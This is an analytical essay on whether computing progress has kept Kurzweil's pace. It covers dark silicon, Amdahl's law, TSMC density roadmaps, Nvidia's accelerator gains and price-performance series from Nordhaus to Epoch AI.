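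In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) estimated how much power limits would hold back future chips. They took the best combinations of speed and power among real processors and projected them over the next five manufacturing generations. Then they searched for the chip design that would run a set of highly parallel programs fastest within a fixed area and power limit. Even the best design would have to keep 21 percent of the chip powered off at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8 nanometres. By 2024 the programs would run only 7.9 times faster on average, compared with 32 times if speed had doubled every generation. The paper calls this a "nearly 24-fold gap", but 24 is the difference between the two numbers, and their ratio is about four.

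These projections assumed that clock speeds would almost quadruple between 2010 and 2024, as the industry's road map then predicted, but actual speeds fell far short of that. The power limit was not fixed, however, and chipmakers raised it where better cooling allowed. They also mostly ran all cores more slowly instead of turning some off, as in Hennessy's Intel example, so the main effect of the power limit has been slower cores.

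Even with unlimited power, extra cores help only with work that can be divided. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the largest possible speed-up. If a share s of the original running time is serial, meaning that only one core can work on it, and N cores share the rest equally, the program runs

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

times as fast. However many cores there are, the speed-up can't exceed 1/s.

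| Serial share of the work | 8 cores | 64 cores | Unlimited cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 60 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 7.5 | 39 | 100 |
| 4% | 6.3 | 18 | 25 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 8.8 | 10 |

Hennessy and Patterson estimate that a program with 1 percent serial work runs about 35 times faster on 64 cores than on one, slightly less than the 39 times given by Amdahl's law. By their figures, about 45 percent of the energy is wasted, because the other cores use power while they wait for one core to finish the serial work. Real programs also lose time when cores exchange data.

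Amdahl's law limits word processors and web browsers much more than graphics or neural networks, where nearly all the work consists of similar calculations that can run side by side. This is why accelerators gained far more from parallel design than general-purpose processors did.

### Transistor density and cost in 2026

Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because chips with more and more transistors would have melted. That is true of chips whose clocks also keep getting faster. Manufacturers have kept adding transistors for almost twenty years since Dennard scaling faltered, partly by holding clock speeds down and partly by using many of the new transistors for cache, most of which is idle at any moment.

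Transistor counts have fallen behind Moore's schedule. Hennessy and Patterson found that by 2018 Intel's processors had about one-fifteenth as many transistors as Moore's 1975 forecast implied, and Patterson (2023) repeated the figure in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*. That gap is almost four doublings, or about eight years at Moore's rate of one doubling every two years. If it all opened after 2000, when Hennessy and Patterson think the slowdown began, Intel's transistor counts doubled about every three and a half years between then and 2018. The Our World in Data series stays closer to Moore's line because it includes other companies, which were making larger chips by then.

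The plans of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, suggest that density will grow more slowly still. Its N2 process, the "2-nanometre" generation (such names no longer refer to any dimension), went into volume production at the end of 2025. TSMC (2025) announced the successor, A14, for 2028, and TSMC (2026) added three more processes. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) compared them.

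| Process | Gain in density | Compared with | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | 7–10% | N2P, an improved N2 | 2027 |
| N2U | 2–3%, logic only | N2P | 2028 |
| A14 | 20%, or 23% for logic | N2 | 2028 |
| A13 | 6% | A14 | 2029 |
| A12 | Not disclosed | A16 | 2029 |

From TSMC's N2 process to A13, the density of logic (the circuits that calculate, as opposed to memory) will rise by about 30 percent in four years, whereas doubling every two years would have quadrupled it. At 30 percent every four years, density doubles about once a decade, which is also the rate Patterson gave in 2023. A12, which follows A16 in TSMC's processes for AI and other data-centre chips, would reach about the same density as A13 if it improves on A16 as much as A14 does on N2, as Tom's Hardware expects.

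Memory has shrunk less than logic. The smallest standard cache cell was 0.021 square micrometres in TSMC's 5-nanometre process of 2020 and the same size three years later in N3E, its main 3-nanometre process. At the 2-nanometre generation, TSMC and Intel have both reported about 38 million bits per square millimetre, a little over a tenth more than before. A14 may improve on this. TSMC's 20 percent figure for A14 applies to a chip with half its area in logic, 30 percent in memory and 20 percent in analogue circuits. Since logic gains 23 percent, memory and analogue circuits together must gain about 17 percent.

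A process that is 20 percent denser makes transistors cheaper only if a wafer costs less than 20 percent more. For A13, the increase in wafer cost has to stay below 6 percent. Hennessy said in 2019 that the decline in cost per transistor was slowing faster than the growth in density because factories had become so expensive. By 2023, Patterson had concluded that transistors were no longer getting cheaper and that wafer prices were rising faster than performance.

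Manufacturers' choices are consistent with this. TSMC doesn't plan to use the newest printing machines, known as High-NA, for any process through 2029, and one of its executives called them "very, very expensive." Intel does plan to use them, for its 14A process from 2027 or 2028. Processor designers increasingly split a chip into smaller pieces, called chiplets, and make only some of them with the latest process. In one AMD server processor, the cores are on 7-nanometre chiplets, while the circuits that connect them to the rest of the computer are on an older 12-nanometre one. A defect also spoils less silicon when the pieces are smaller.

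Transistor counts can rise much faster than density if the product gets bigger. TSMC now makes packages with 5.5 times the area its lithography machines can expose at once, and it plans packages of 14 times that area for 2028, which would provide 2.5 times as much room for silicon in about two years. But a package that is larger only because it holds more silicon also costs more and uses more electricity, so the extra size alone adds little to computing power per dollar.

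### A ceiling without a warning

Critics of exponential forecasts were right that clock speed and single-thread performance would level off. But Kurzweil expected every paradigm to level off, so the flattening doesn't show whether he or Modis was right. It does count against anyone who extrapolated the growth of the 1990s without asking what drove it.

Clock speed is also a problem for Modis's method, because it didn't follow a logistic curve. A logistic curve that starts out growing by 40 percent a year takes about 13 years to get from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling, and its growth rate falls the whole way. If the ceiling for clock speed was 4 gigahertz, Intel reached 10 percent of it in 1998, with a 400-megahertz Pentium II, and 90 percent in 2004, with a 3.6-gigahertz Pentium 4. Growth averaged about 40 percent a year over those six years, so someone watching for the growth rate to decline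 would have had almost no warning.

Engineers had warning of the problems that ended Dennard scaling, because they understood how transistors work. The forum comment *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* notes that a 1995 paper co-written by Dennard had a section on why the threshold voltage could not keep shrinking, but that people in the industry were much less sure whether someone would find a way round the problem. In 2006 Dennard and his colleagues listed another obstacle: the insulating layer under the gate had become so thin that current was passing straight through it. Intel got round this the following year by changing the material. Nobody has yet found an equally practical way round the leakage that stopped the voltage from falling.

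The losses are a serious problem for Kurzweil's steady-rate claim, because the growth he reported in 2005 came from transistors becoming both cheaper and faster. Clock speeds stopped adding much to that growth within a year of his book, and if Patterson is right, cheaper transistors had stopped adding to it by 2023. In that case, most further growth has to come from how designers use the transistors they have.

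## Did parallel and specialized chips take over?

Designers found ways to get far more neural-network computation out of transistors. Nvidia's 2022 H100 accelerator performs up to a thousand times as many neural-network operations per second as its 2012 K20X accelerator. Both chips are built for computations that divide into many similar pieces. Ordinary processor cores gained little speed in the same decade.

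### More arithmetic from the same power

A general-purpose processor uses most of its energy to fetch and decode instructions, collect the numbers they apply to and predict which instruction will come next. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), gives the example of an Arm processor core of the kind used in phones. One instruction takes about 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while adding two 16-bit numbers takes 0.03 picojoules.

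An accelerator avoids most of this overhead. A graphics processor (GPU), the most common kind, has thousands of simple arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different numbers, and it doesn't predict which instructions come next. Dally puts its overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction. That is still 20 times the energy of the arithmetic if the instruction performs only one multiplication and one addition, so Nvidia introduced instructions that do more. Since 2017, a single instruction has been able to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) and add the result to a third.

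| Instruction | Arithmetic operations | Energy for arithmetic, picojoules | Overhead, share of total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 2 | 1.5 | 95% |
| Four multiplications and additions | 8 | 6 | 83% |
| 4 × 4 matrix multiplication | 128 | 110 | 21% |

Dally's slides show overheads of 2,000, 500 and 22 percent because they give the first two as percentages of the arithmetic energy and the last as a percentage of the total. Energy per operation falls about 14-fold from the top row to the bottom.

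Using fewer bits per number saves energy too. Multiplying two numbers means combining every bit of one with every bit of the other, so halving the bits cuts the work to about a quarter. Keeping data close to the arithmetic unit saves even more. By Dally's figures, multiplying a 32-bit number takes about 4 picojoules, while reading it takes 5 from a small memory beside the arithmetic unit, about 50 from a large memory elsewhere on the chip and 640 from a separate memory chip. Designers therefore store numbers near the arithmetic unit and reuse them as often as possible. For data that won't fit on the chip, they put stacks of memory chips next to it in the same package.

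Neural networks suit this design because nearly all their work is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications but only 2n² input numbers, so the chip can use each number n times. The order of the steps hardly depends on the data, so the chip rarely has to predict what to do next. Neural networks also work well despite rounding errors that would be unacceptable in accounting. A web browser or a database does a few operations on each piece of data and then uses the result to choose its next step. Because those steps must run in sequence, most of an accelerator's units would sit idle, as Amdahl's law predicts.

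Google went further with its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Patterson recounts that in 2013 the company considered what would happen if 100 million people spoke to their phones for three minutes a day. With ordinary processors, it would have had to double its data centres. Its engineers designed a chip around one large matrix multiplier, left out the caches and the circuits for speculative execution, and had it running 15 months after the project began. According to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, it was 29 times as fast as an ordinary processor and 80 times as energy-efficient.

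### Where the thousandfold gain came from

Dally divided Nvidia's gain into four factors. In a later Singapore lecture, published as *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (Dally, 2026), he extended the calculation to Blackwell, the generation Nvidia introduced in 2024.

| Source of gain | 2012 to H100 | 2012 to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | about 13 (implied) |
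| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies in one package | – | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Sparsity works because many of a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are close to zero. Developers set two in every four weights to zero and retrain the network to compensate. The chip then skips the multiplications that use the zeroed weights.

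The factors for the H100 multiply to exactly 1,000, which matches the chips' rated speeds of 3.94 trillion and 4,000 trillion operations per second. But the K20X's rating is for 32-bit numbers, whereas the H100's is for 8-bit numbers and counts multiplications the chip skips. The next table converts the ratings to 16-bit numbers without sparsity. For the A100, H100 and Blackwell, this means dividing by two for sparsity and by two again for each halving of the bits below 16. The K20X had no faster 16-bit mode, so its rating stays the same. Rubin's figures come from Nvidia's specifications.

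| Accelerator | Year | Headline speed, trillions per second | Headline format | 16-bit speed without sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.94 | 32-bit | 3.94 |
| P100 | 2016 | 21 | 16-bit | 21 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 16-bit | 125 |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | 8-bit, sparse | 312 |
| H100 | 2022 | 4,000 | 8-bit, sparse | 1,000 |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 20,000 | 4-bit, sparse | 2,500 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 50,000 | 4-bit | 4,000 |

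The headline speed rose almost 13,000-fold in fourteen years, doubling about once a year. The 16-bit speed rose about a thousandfold, including a sixfold jump in the year the V100 introduced the matrix instruction. Since then, the 16-bit speed has doubled about every 1.8 years. Blackwell and Rubin each contain two dies, so the speed per die has doubled only about every 2.25 years.

Comparing 4-bit speeds makes recent progress look faster than comparing 16-bit speeds. Without sparsity, Blackwell performs about 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Nvidia rates Rubin at 35,000 trillion for training and 50,000 trillion for inference (running a finished model). Rubin is therefore at least 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell at 4 bits but only 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits, because Nvidia designed it mainly for low-precision arithmetic. The 3.5-fold improvement applies only to tasks where 4-bit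 numbers work as well as more precise ones. They often do for running neural networks, but a weather model would gain little from them.

Peak ratings also leave out improvements in software. Dally said that six months of tuning made the same H100 chips 2.5 to 3 times as fast on an industry benchmark. Nvidia had submitted its first results within about a week of getting the chips, so some of that gain came from tuning it hadn't yet had time to do.

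### Which gains can happen again?

Nvidia has halved the number of bits used to store each number three times, from 32 to 4, and only two more halvings are possible before a single bit remains. Those two will give another fourfold speedup if each doubles the speed, or at most sixteenfold if the work falls with the square of the number of bits, as it does for multiplication. Dally described each past halving as giving about a fourfold gain, but three such gains would multiply to 64, and he credited number formats with a gain of only 32 times.

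Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so Nvidia's 4-bit format gives every group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor, which brings the average size to 4.5 bits per number. The scale also cuts off rare extreme values so that the sixteen available values lie where most of the numbers are. Dally estimated that choosing the cut-off well makes 4 bits nearly as accurate as 6. He expects future chips to go well below four bits and pointed out that compression can store a number in less than one bit on average. That would save memory and the energy used to move data, but an arithmetic unit still needs at least one bit to work on.

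Complex instructions can add little more efficiency. Dally put their overhead in current GPUs at about 11 percent, so eliminating it would improve efficiency by about an eighth at most. Sparsity could double the speed again if networks worked well with three zeros in every four weights. But Dally spent years on designs for irregular patterns of zeros before settling on the fixed pattern, and he called several of his published attempts bad ideas. Adding dies can keep increasing speed, but each one also increases the cost of silicon and the power needed.

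An audience member in Singapore doubted that these methods could again increase the computing used to train a leading model ten-millionfold in ten years. In Dally's estimate of the earlier ten-millionfold growth, improvements in a single GPU contributed a factor of only 5,000, and companies got the remaining factor of 2,000 by using more GPUs at once. Dally conceded that the easy gains were gone but thought there was "still room for a bunch of doublings."

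Designers can also specialize chips further. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) reports a widespread belief that running AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, will require more specialized hardware, and cites Nvidia's Rubin CPX as an early example. The risk is that algorithms change. DeepSeek's V3 model used a new method for attention, the step in which a language model relates words to one another. Dally noted that a chip with the old method wired in would have been useless for V3.

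### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) predicted in *The Accelerator Wall* that the gains from chip specialization would run out. They tried to separate the gains due to design from those due to better transistors. Using the datasheets of 1,612 general-purpose processors and 1,001 GPUs, they modeled how fast a chip should be, given its size, manufacturing process, clock speed and power. They then divided each accelerator's improvement by the improvement the model predicted, and called the result the chip specialization return. If it stays at 1, better transistors account for all of the improvement.

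| Application | Total gain in speed | Specialization return |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, dedicated chips | about 600-fold | about 2 |
| Video decoding, dedicated chips | 64-fold | below 1 for the fastest |
| Game graphics, GPUs | up to 16-fold | 1.0–1.6 |
| Image recognition, reprogrammable chips | 9- to 24-fold | up to 6 |

Bitcoin mining shows the pattern most clearly. The best dedicated chips did about 600,000 times as much work per unit of area as an early general-purpose processor, but only 600 times as much as the first dedicated chips. Most of the gain from better design came with the switch to dedicated hardware. After that, mining chips mainly moved to newer manufacturing processes, because the calculation never changes and there is a limited number of ways to design a circuit for it. Image recognition was the exception, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed to the field being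 new, and they expected its returns to level off as well.

"The Accelerator Wall: Limits of Chip Specialization" assumed that transistors would stop improving at the 5-nanometre generation, as an industry road map then projected. On that basis it forecast a further gain of 1.4 to 2.5 times for game graphics and 2.1 to 3.4 times for image recognition. TSMC has since put 3- and 2-nanometre processes into production, so the assumption was wrong and the forecasts no longer set a limit.

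Their argument has held up better than their dates. We can roughly repeat their calculation for newer chips by dividing the 16-bit speeds above by the number of transistors. The V100 and A100 each perform about 6 trillion operations per second per billion transistors, and the H100, Blackwell and Rubin each perform about 12 trillion. At a fixed number format, designers have doubled the speed they get per transistor once in nine years. The rest of the increase in speed has come from using more transistors.

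Dally credits manufacturing with only a factor of 3 because he counts the improvement in performance per watt. Counting transistors instead gives a factor of 29, from 7.1 billion in the K20X to 208 billion in Blackwell. Multiplying that by Dally's factors of 32 for smaller numbers and 2 for sparsity gives nearly 1,900. The remaining factor of 2.7 roughly matches the increase in clock speed, from 0.7 gigahertz to almost 2. Both calculations are reasonable, because the two kinds of progress depended on each other. Blackwell could power so many transistors at once only because it used smaller numbers and spent less energy on instructions, and it needed those transistors for the extra arithmetic units.

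### Memory and the capacity to run agents

Running a language model requires fast memory as well as fast arithmetic. Dally described two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, so the chip can use each weight it fetches for many tokens (words or parts of words), and arithmetic is the bottleneck. The model then generates its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the weights the model uses, so memory is the bottleneck. Serving many users together helps, because the chip can then read the weights once to produce a token for each of them.

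Memory bandwidth has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. The K20X could read 0.25 terabytes per second and the H100 can read 3.4, a gain of about 14 times, while peak arithmetic rose a thousandfold. If each number takes up a quarter of the space, the H100 can read about 54 times as many numbers per second. A chip with a very high peak rating can therefore still spend much of its time waiting for data.

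In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), Jason Li of Epoch AI proposed an index that combines arithmetic speed with memory and communication between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to chip sales and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' total 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. Capacity per unit of arithmetic therefore rose by almost 80 percent, which Li attributed largely to newer chips.

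This is good evidence that designers can still improve whole systems after the easy gains in arithmetic are gone. But one year is a short period, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. Most of the 4.6-fold increase also came from companies buying more chips, so it doesn't measure growth in price-performance.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that the growth extends beyond Nvidia. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the previous quarter. The total computing power of the chips it shipped doubled over the same period.

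### Are accelerators a new paradigm?

Parallel and specialized chips can reasonably be considered a new paradigm in Kurzweil's sense. His paradigms are methods of computing, and replacing a few fast cores with thousands of simple units is a different method. Fast growth resumed once neural networks moved to these chips. They still use transistors on integrated circuits, but that need not rule them out, because the move from Kurzweil's fourth paradigm (discrete transistors) to his fifth (integrated circuits) also kept the transistor and changed only how manufacturers made and connected it.

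The case against counting accelerators as a new paradigm is stronger. Engineers could keep improving integrated circuits for decades by shrinking transistors, but accelerators have no equivalent method. Their largest gains came from removing unneeded precision and control circuits, which can only go so far, and from using more of the transistors that the fifth paradigm was already producing. They are best described as a late S-curve within that paradigm. Their gains still support Kurzweil's argument, because he measured computation per dollar and did not require every improvement to come from a new device, but they are not the successor he predicted.

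That successor was three-dimensional molecular computing, and only the three-dimensional part has arrived, still in silicon. Flash memory chips now have more than 200 layers of storage cells, and the memory beside an accelerator is made of stacked chips. Logic is harder to stack because it produces more heat. Blackwell's two dies lie side by side. Intel's Xeon 6+ does stack its cores on chiplets that hold cache, but two layers are far from the dense three-dimensional circuits Kurzweil had in mind.

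His other candidates have made less progress as general replacements for silicon. The four kinds of AI chip that Peake says have reached real deployment are all digital silicon: GPUs, chips built around a matrix multiplier such as the TPU, Cerebras's wafer-sized processors, and Groq's language-model chips.

- **Optical computing** is still in development, though researchers reported all-optical circuits with clock rates above 100 gigahertz in 2025. Data centres already use light to carry data between machines.
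- **Analog computing**, which represents numbers as continuous quantities such as voltages, has attracted start-ups but is also missing from Peake's list of deployed designs.
- **Carbon nanotubes** are further behind. A team at MIT built a working nanotube processor in 2019 with about 14,000 transistors. Rubin has 336 billion.

Dally said in 2026 that non-silicon computing was not yet competitive. He works for a company that sells silicon, but the lack of deployed alternatives supports his claim. Kurzweil's account requires another technology to take over from silicon logic when shrinking ends. No alternative is currently in a position to do so if shrinking ends within the next decade.

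### The fast lane and the slow lane

Accelerators took over AI, but most other software gained little from them. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2019) explains why this matters economically. For decades, better processors attracted more buyers, whose money paid for further improvements. Everyone benefited because they all bought much the same kind of chip.

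Specialized chips made little commercial sense while ordinary processors were improving rapidly. Suppose a specialized chip is ten times as fast as an ordinary processor when it goes on sale. Ordinary processors would catch up in five and a half years at their earlier improvement rate of 52 percent a year. At the 3.5 percent a year that Hennessy and Patterson measured after 2015, catching up would take 67 years. The slowdown therefore made specialized chips worth designing.

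Thompson and Spanuth (2021) warned that computing was splitting into a "fast lane" of applications that run on powerful specialized processors and a "slow lane" of applications that depend on general-purpose chips, whose progress is fading. This is a serious objection to Kurzweil's argument because he described a trend in computing as a whole. A chart that follows general-purpose processors until 2010 and AI accelerators afterwards switches to different hardware just as the original trend falters.

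His defenders can answer that only the fast-improving kind of computing mattered for his forecast. He wanted to know when machines would match the human brain, and his forecasts from 2000 onward already counted neural-network calculations. AI turned out to need the kind of work that accelerators do well.

That was not entirely luck, because researchers try out ideas on the hardware they have, which gives methods that run well on GPUs an advantage. An audience member raised this with Dally, who saw nothing wrong with it. If some better approach to AI needs long chains of dependent steps, it has had to compete on chips that barely improved, while the chips used for parallel methods became thousands of times faster.

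AI also still depends on processors that are improving slowly. Agents search files, compile programs and run tests, and much of that work runs on ordinary CPUs. Nvidia's Blackwell cabinet contains 36 CPUs alongside its 72 GPUs. As GPUs get faster, the work done outside them takes up a larger share of an agent's running time.

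## Has computing power per dollar kept its pace?

A dollar buys far more computation than it did in 2000, but far less than Kurzweil's formula predicts. For 2026 the formula gives about 10^17 calculations per second for $1,000. Recent Nvidia chips fall short of that by a factor of 70 to 30,000, depending mainly on how many bits each calculation uses. The price-performance of ordinary processors has almost stopped improving, while that of AI chips still doubles about every 1.7 years.

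### Two centuries of prices

The economist William Nordhaus built the longest series in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), using prices and speeds for 253 devices, the latest from 2006. He measured speed relative to a person calculating by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds. He compared early machines by how fast they added and later ones by standard test programs, and worked out what each cost to own and run. Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

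Almost all of that came after the early 1940s. Before 1945, costs fell by only 0.6 percent a year in Nordhaus's regression, too little to distinguish from zero, and the trend broke most clearly in 1944. In an earlier version, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), Nordhaus put the improvement in the century before the Second World War at perhaps a factor of ten. (The chart in that version is safe to use only for growth rates, because its vertical axis is about seven orders of magnitude away from other sources, as AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* points out.)

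Kurzweil's formula implies that price-performance rose about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940. In Nordhaus's data, the typical cost of a calculation fell less than sixfold between the late nineteenth century and the 1940s. One likely reason for the difference is that Nordhaus counts operating costs as well as the price of the machine. He also warns that his data from before 1945 may contain large errors. But if they are roughly right, computing went from near-stagnation to rapid growth in a single step, rather than accelerating smoothly as Kurzweil's formula implies.

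The next table converts Nordhaus's growth rates into doubling times and compares them with the formula's at the middle of each period.

| Period | Nordhaus, doubling time | Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

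Computing power per dollar grew faster after 1985 than before, which supports Kurzweil, but its growth had slowed over the previous three decades. Nordhaus couldn't explain the slow years and left the question open. Someone extending the trend in 1985 would have forecast a lasting slowdown, but the fastest decade on record was about to begin.

In 2003 Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher who had studied the history of Moore's law, went further and denied that semiconductors had improved exponentially at all. He argued that growth rates had varied from one period to the next, and that people had preserved Moore's law by changing both the doubling time and the quantity that was supposed to double. Kurzweil replied that different measures have different doubling times but each grows exponentially.

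Tuomi was right that the rate was never constant, as the table shows. But Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, which averages to a doubling about every two years for 29 years. An exponential with a fluctuating rate describes that growth well. Tuomi's objection is stronger against the double exponential, because the only evidence for a double exponential is changes in the rate.

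### The slowdown after 2005

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton extended Nordhaus's work to 2022. They matched processors' scores on the SPEC test programs to their launch prices, and let the growth rate change in 2005 and 2015. For graphics processors, they used Epoch AI's data on 32-bit arithmetic. They also combined the two kinds of chip, weighting them by their shares of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers.

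The paper gives growth rates as percentages per year, but they are changes in the base-10 logarithm, so "8 percent" means growth of about 21 percent a year. The doubling times are as follows.

| Period | Ordinary processors | Graphics processors | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 1.5 years | – | 1.6 years |
| 2005–2015 | 3.4 years | 2.1 years | 3.0 years |
| 2015–2022 | 21 years | 3.7 years | 5.1 years |

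The 21-year figure is an average of four tests, and on one of them the cost of computation rose after 2015. The two tests that measure how much work a processor completes when all its cores are busy give a doubling time of about 6.5 years. Coyle and Hampton conclude that the decline in costs has slowed since the mid-2010s "but not earlier." Yet their figures show an earlier slowdown, since the rate of improvement for ordinary processors more than halved in 2005, about when Dennard scaling ended. The speed of processors with many cores, not adjusted for price, did keep growing at its earlier pace until 2015.

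Other estimates for the same years are similar. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled every 2.5 years for graphics processors in general and every 2.1 years for those used in machine learning. AI Impacts found a doubling time of 3.7 years near the top of its data, with no sign of slowing by early 2017.

### Testing Kurzweil's formula

The formula gives 1.1 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023 and 1.1 × 10^17 in 2026, a tenfold rise in three years. The $1,000 is in roughly year-2000 dollars, equivalent to about $1,770 in 2023 and $1,920 in 2026.

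The consumer chips in the test are Nvidia's RTX 4090, with a list price of $1,599, and the RTX 5090, at $1,999. The data-centre chips are the H100 and the GB300. Nvidia publishes no list prices for these, so the test uses Epoch AI's estimates of what buyers paid, which are $30,000 for the H100 in 2023 and an implied price of about $42,000 for the GB300. Both newer chips went on sale in 2025, and the test treats them as the chips available in 2026. The lowest precision is 8-bit floating point for the older pair and 4-bit for the newer pair. All speeds exclude multiplications that a chip skips.

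| Chip and arithmetic | 2023, per $1,000 | Shortfall, orders of magnitude | 2026, per $1,000 | Shortfall, orders of magnitude | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer, 32-bit | 9.1 × 10^13 | 2.1 | 1.0 × 10^14 | 3.0 | over 20 years |
| Consumer, lowest precision | 7.3 × 10^14 | 1.2 | 1.6 × 10^15 | 1.8 | 2.6 years |
| Data centre, 32-bit | 4.0 × 10^12 | 3.4 | 3.6 × 10^12 | 4.5 | none |
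| Data centre, lowest precision | 1.2 × 10^14 | 2.0 | 6.7 × 10^14 | 2.2 | 1.2 years |
| Kurzweil's formula | 1.1 × 10^16 | | 1.1 × 10^17 | | 0.9 years |

Every row falls further behind between 2023 and 2026. In 32-bit arithmetic, the consumer cards' performance per dollar rose by about a tenth in three years, nearly all of it because inflation reduced the real cost of a $1,999 list price. The data-centre chips' performance per dollar fell, since Nvidia used the extra silicon for low-precision arithmetic. Even the consumer gain at low precision depends on whether 4-bit integer arithmetic counts. The RTX 4090 could already do it at twice its 8-bit speed, and measured from there, consumer price-performance hardly grew.

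Rubin has no published price, but to match the formula it would have to sell for less than $900, even at its rating of 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second.

The result looks better over a longer period. The RTX 5090's price-performance is 40,000 times the formula's value for 2000 in 32-bit arithmetic and 640,000 times in 4-bit arithmetic, equivalent to doubling every 1.7 and 1.3 years respectively. Both gains exceed the 5,500-fold growth that the twentieth century's average rate would have produced by 2026, but fall short of the 3-million-fold growth that the rate in 2000 would have produced. According to the formula, computers should have reached the RTX 5090's 32-bit price-performance in about 2016 and its 4-bit price-performance in 2020.

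### Kurzweil's own update

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) extended his chart to 2023. It starts in 1939, when programmable computers began, and shows the best price-performance achieved so far. He describes the trend as "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which is ordinary exponential growth, and he described it the same way to Science Friday. Both descriptions omit the double exponential of his earlier work, though he still writes that progress has kept accelerating and that the Singularity is on schedule for 2045.

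By Kurzweil's figures, a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing power in 2024 as when his 2005 book came out, which matches the sixteen-month doubling time he gives elsewhere in the new book. His formula required a gain of about 220,000 times by 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) reports that his data for 2023 fall two orders of magnitude short of his forecast, and that the new book gives no numerical forecast of price-performance. The essay forecasts that $1,000 will buy 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second in 2045, and 10^19 at most. Kurzweil's threshold for that year was 10^26. At sixteen months per doubling, computing would reach that threshold in about 2076.

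Some of the 11,200-fold gain came from changing the kind of chip. That figure implies about 12 million calculations per second per dollar in 2005, roughly what an ordinary personal computer offered. Nvidia's 8800 GTX graphics card, released in 2006, offered about thirty times as much. Kurzweil could fairly answer that he predicted such switches, but each one raises the trend only once. From the 8800 GTX to the best consumer card of 2023, 32-bit price-performance doubled about every 2.2 years.

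Kurzweil's latest data points also change the number format. The last machine on his chart is Google's TPU v5e, at 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. In a 2024 talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he added a new Nvidia chip at half a trillion. The chip was probably Blackwell, whose headline speed is 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, including operations the chip skips. At the price of roughly $37,000 that Epoch AI's data imply, that is just over half a trillion per dollar. Measured in 8-bit operations, without the skipped ones, it delivers about 134 billion per dollar, so nearly all of the apparent fourfold gain disappears.

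### What moves the answer

The choice of number format matters more than any other choice. The table compares the H100 in 2023 with the GB300 in 2026, counting their calculations in four ways.

| Calculations counted | Gain per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.9-fold | none |
| 16-bit | 1.9-fold | 3.2 years |
| All formats, weighted by number of bits | 2.9-fold | 2.0 years |
| Lowest precision each chip offers | 5.7-fold | 1.2 years |

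None of these is wrong. A scientist who simulates the climate needs something like the first row, and a company that runs a chatbot may get something close to the last. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts 32-bit operations, so it leaves out most of Nvidia's improvements since 2017. Epoch AI uses the third method, in which a chip that doubles its speed while halving the number of bits shows no gain.

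Prices reflect market power as well as engineering. By Epoch AI's figures, the H100 gave buyers about a quarter more performance per dollar in late 2025 than in early 2023, because its price fell while inflation continued. Google's TPU v6e delivers nearly six times as much per dollar as the H100, but Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit. If Nvidia keeps 80 to 90 percent of the sale price, as press reports have suggested, selling at cost would give buyers five to ten times as much performance per dollar. That would not close the GB300's shortfall, which is about 160-fold. Even the TPU v6e, priced at Google's cost, falls about 60-fold short of the formula's value for 2025.

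Rental prices cover electricity, buildings and the cloud company's profit as well as hardware. Coyle and Hampton tracked the cost of renting two popular sizes of Amazon's cloud computers in Britain, adjusted for speed. This adjusted cost fell fastest around the end of 2013, when a competitor entered the market, and has fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s. A sudden drop in rental prices may therefore result from competition, without any change in the chips.

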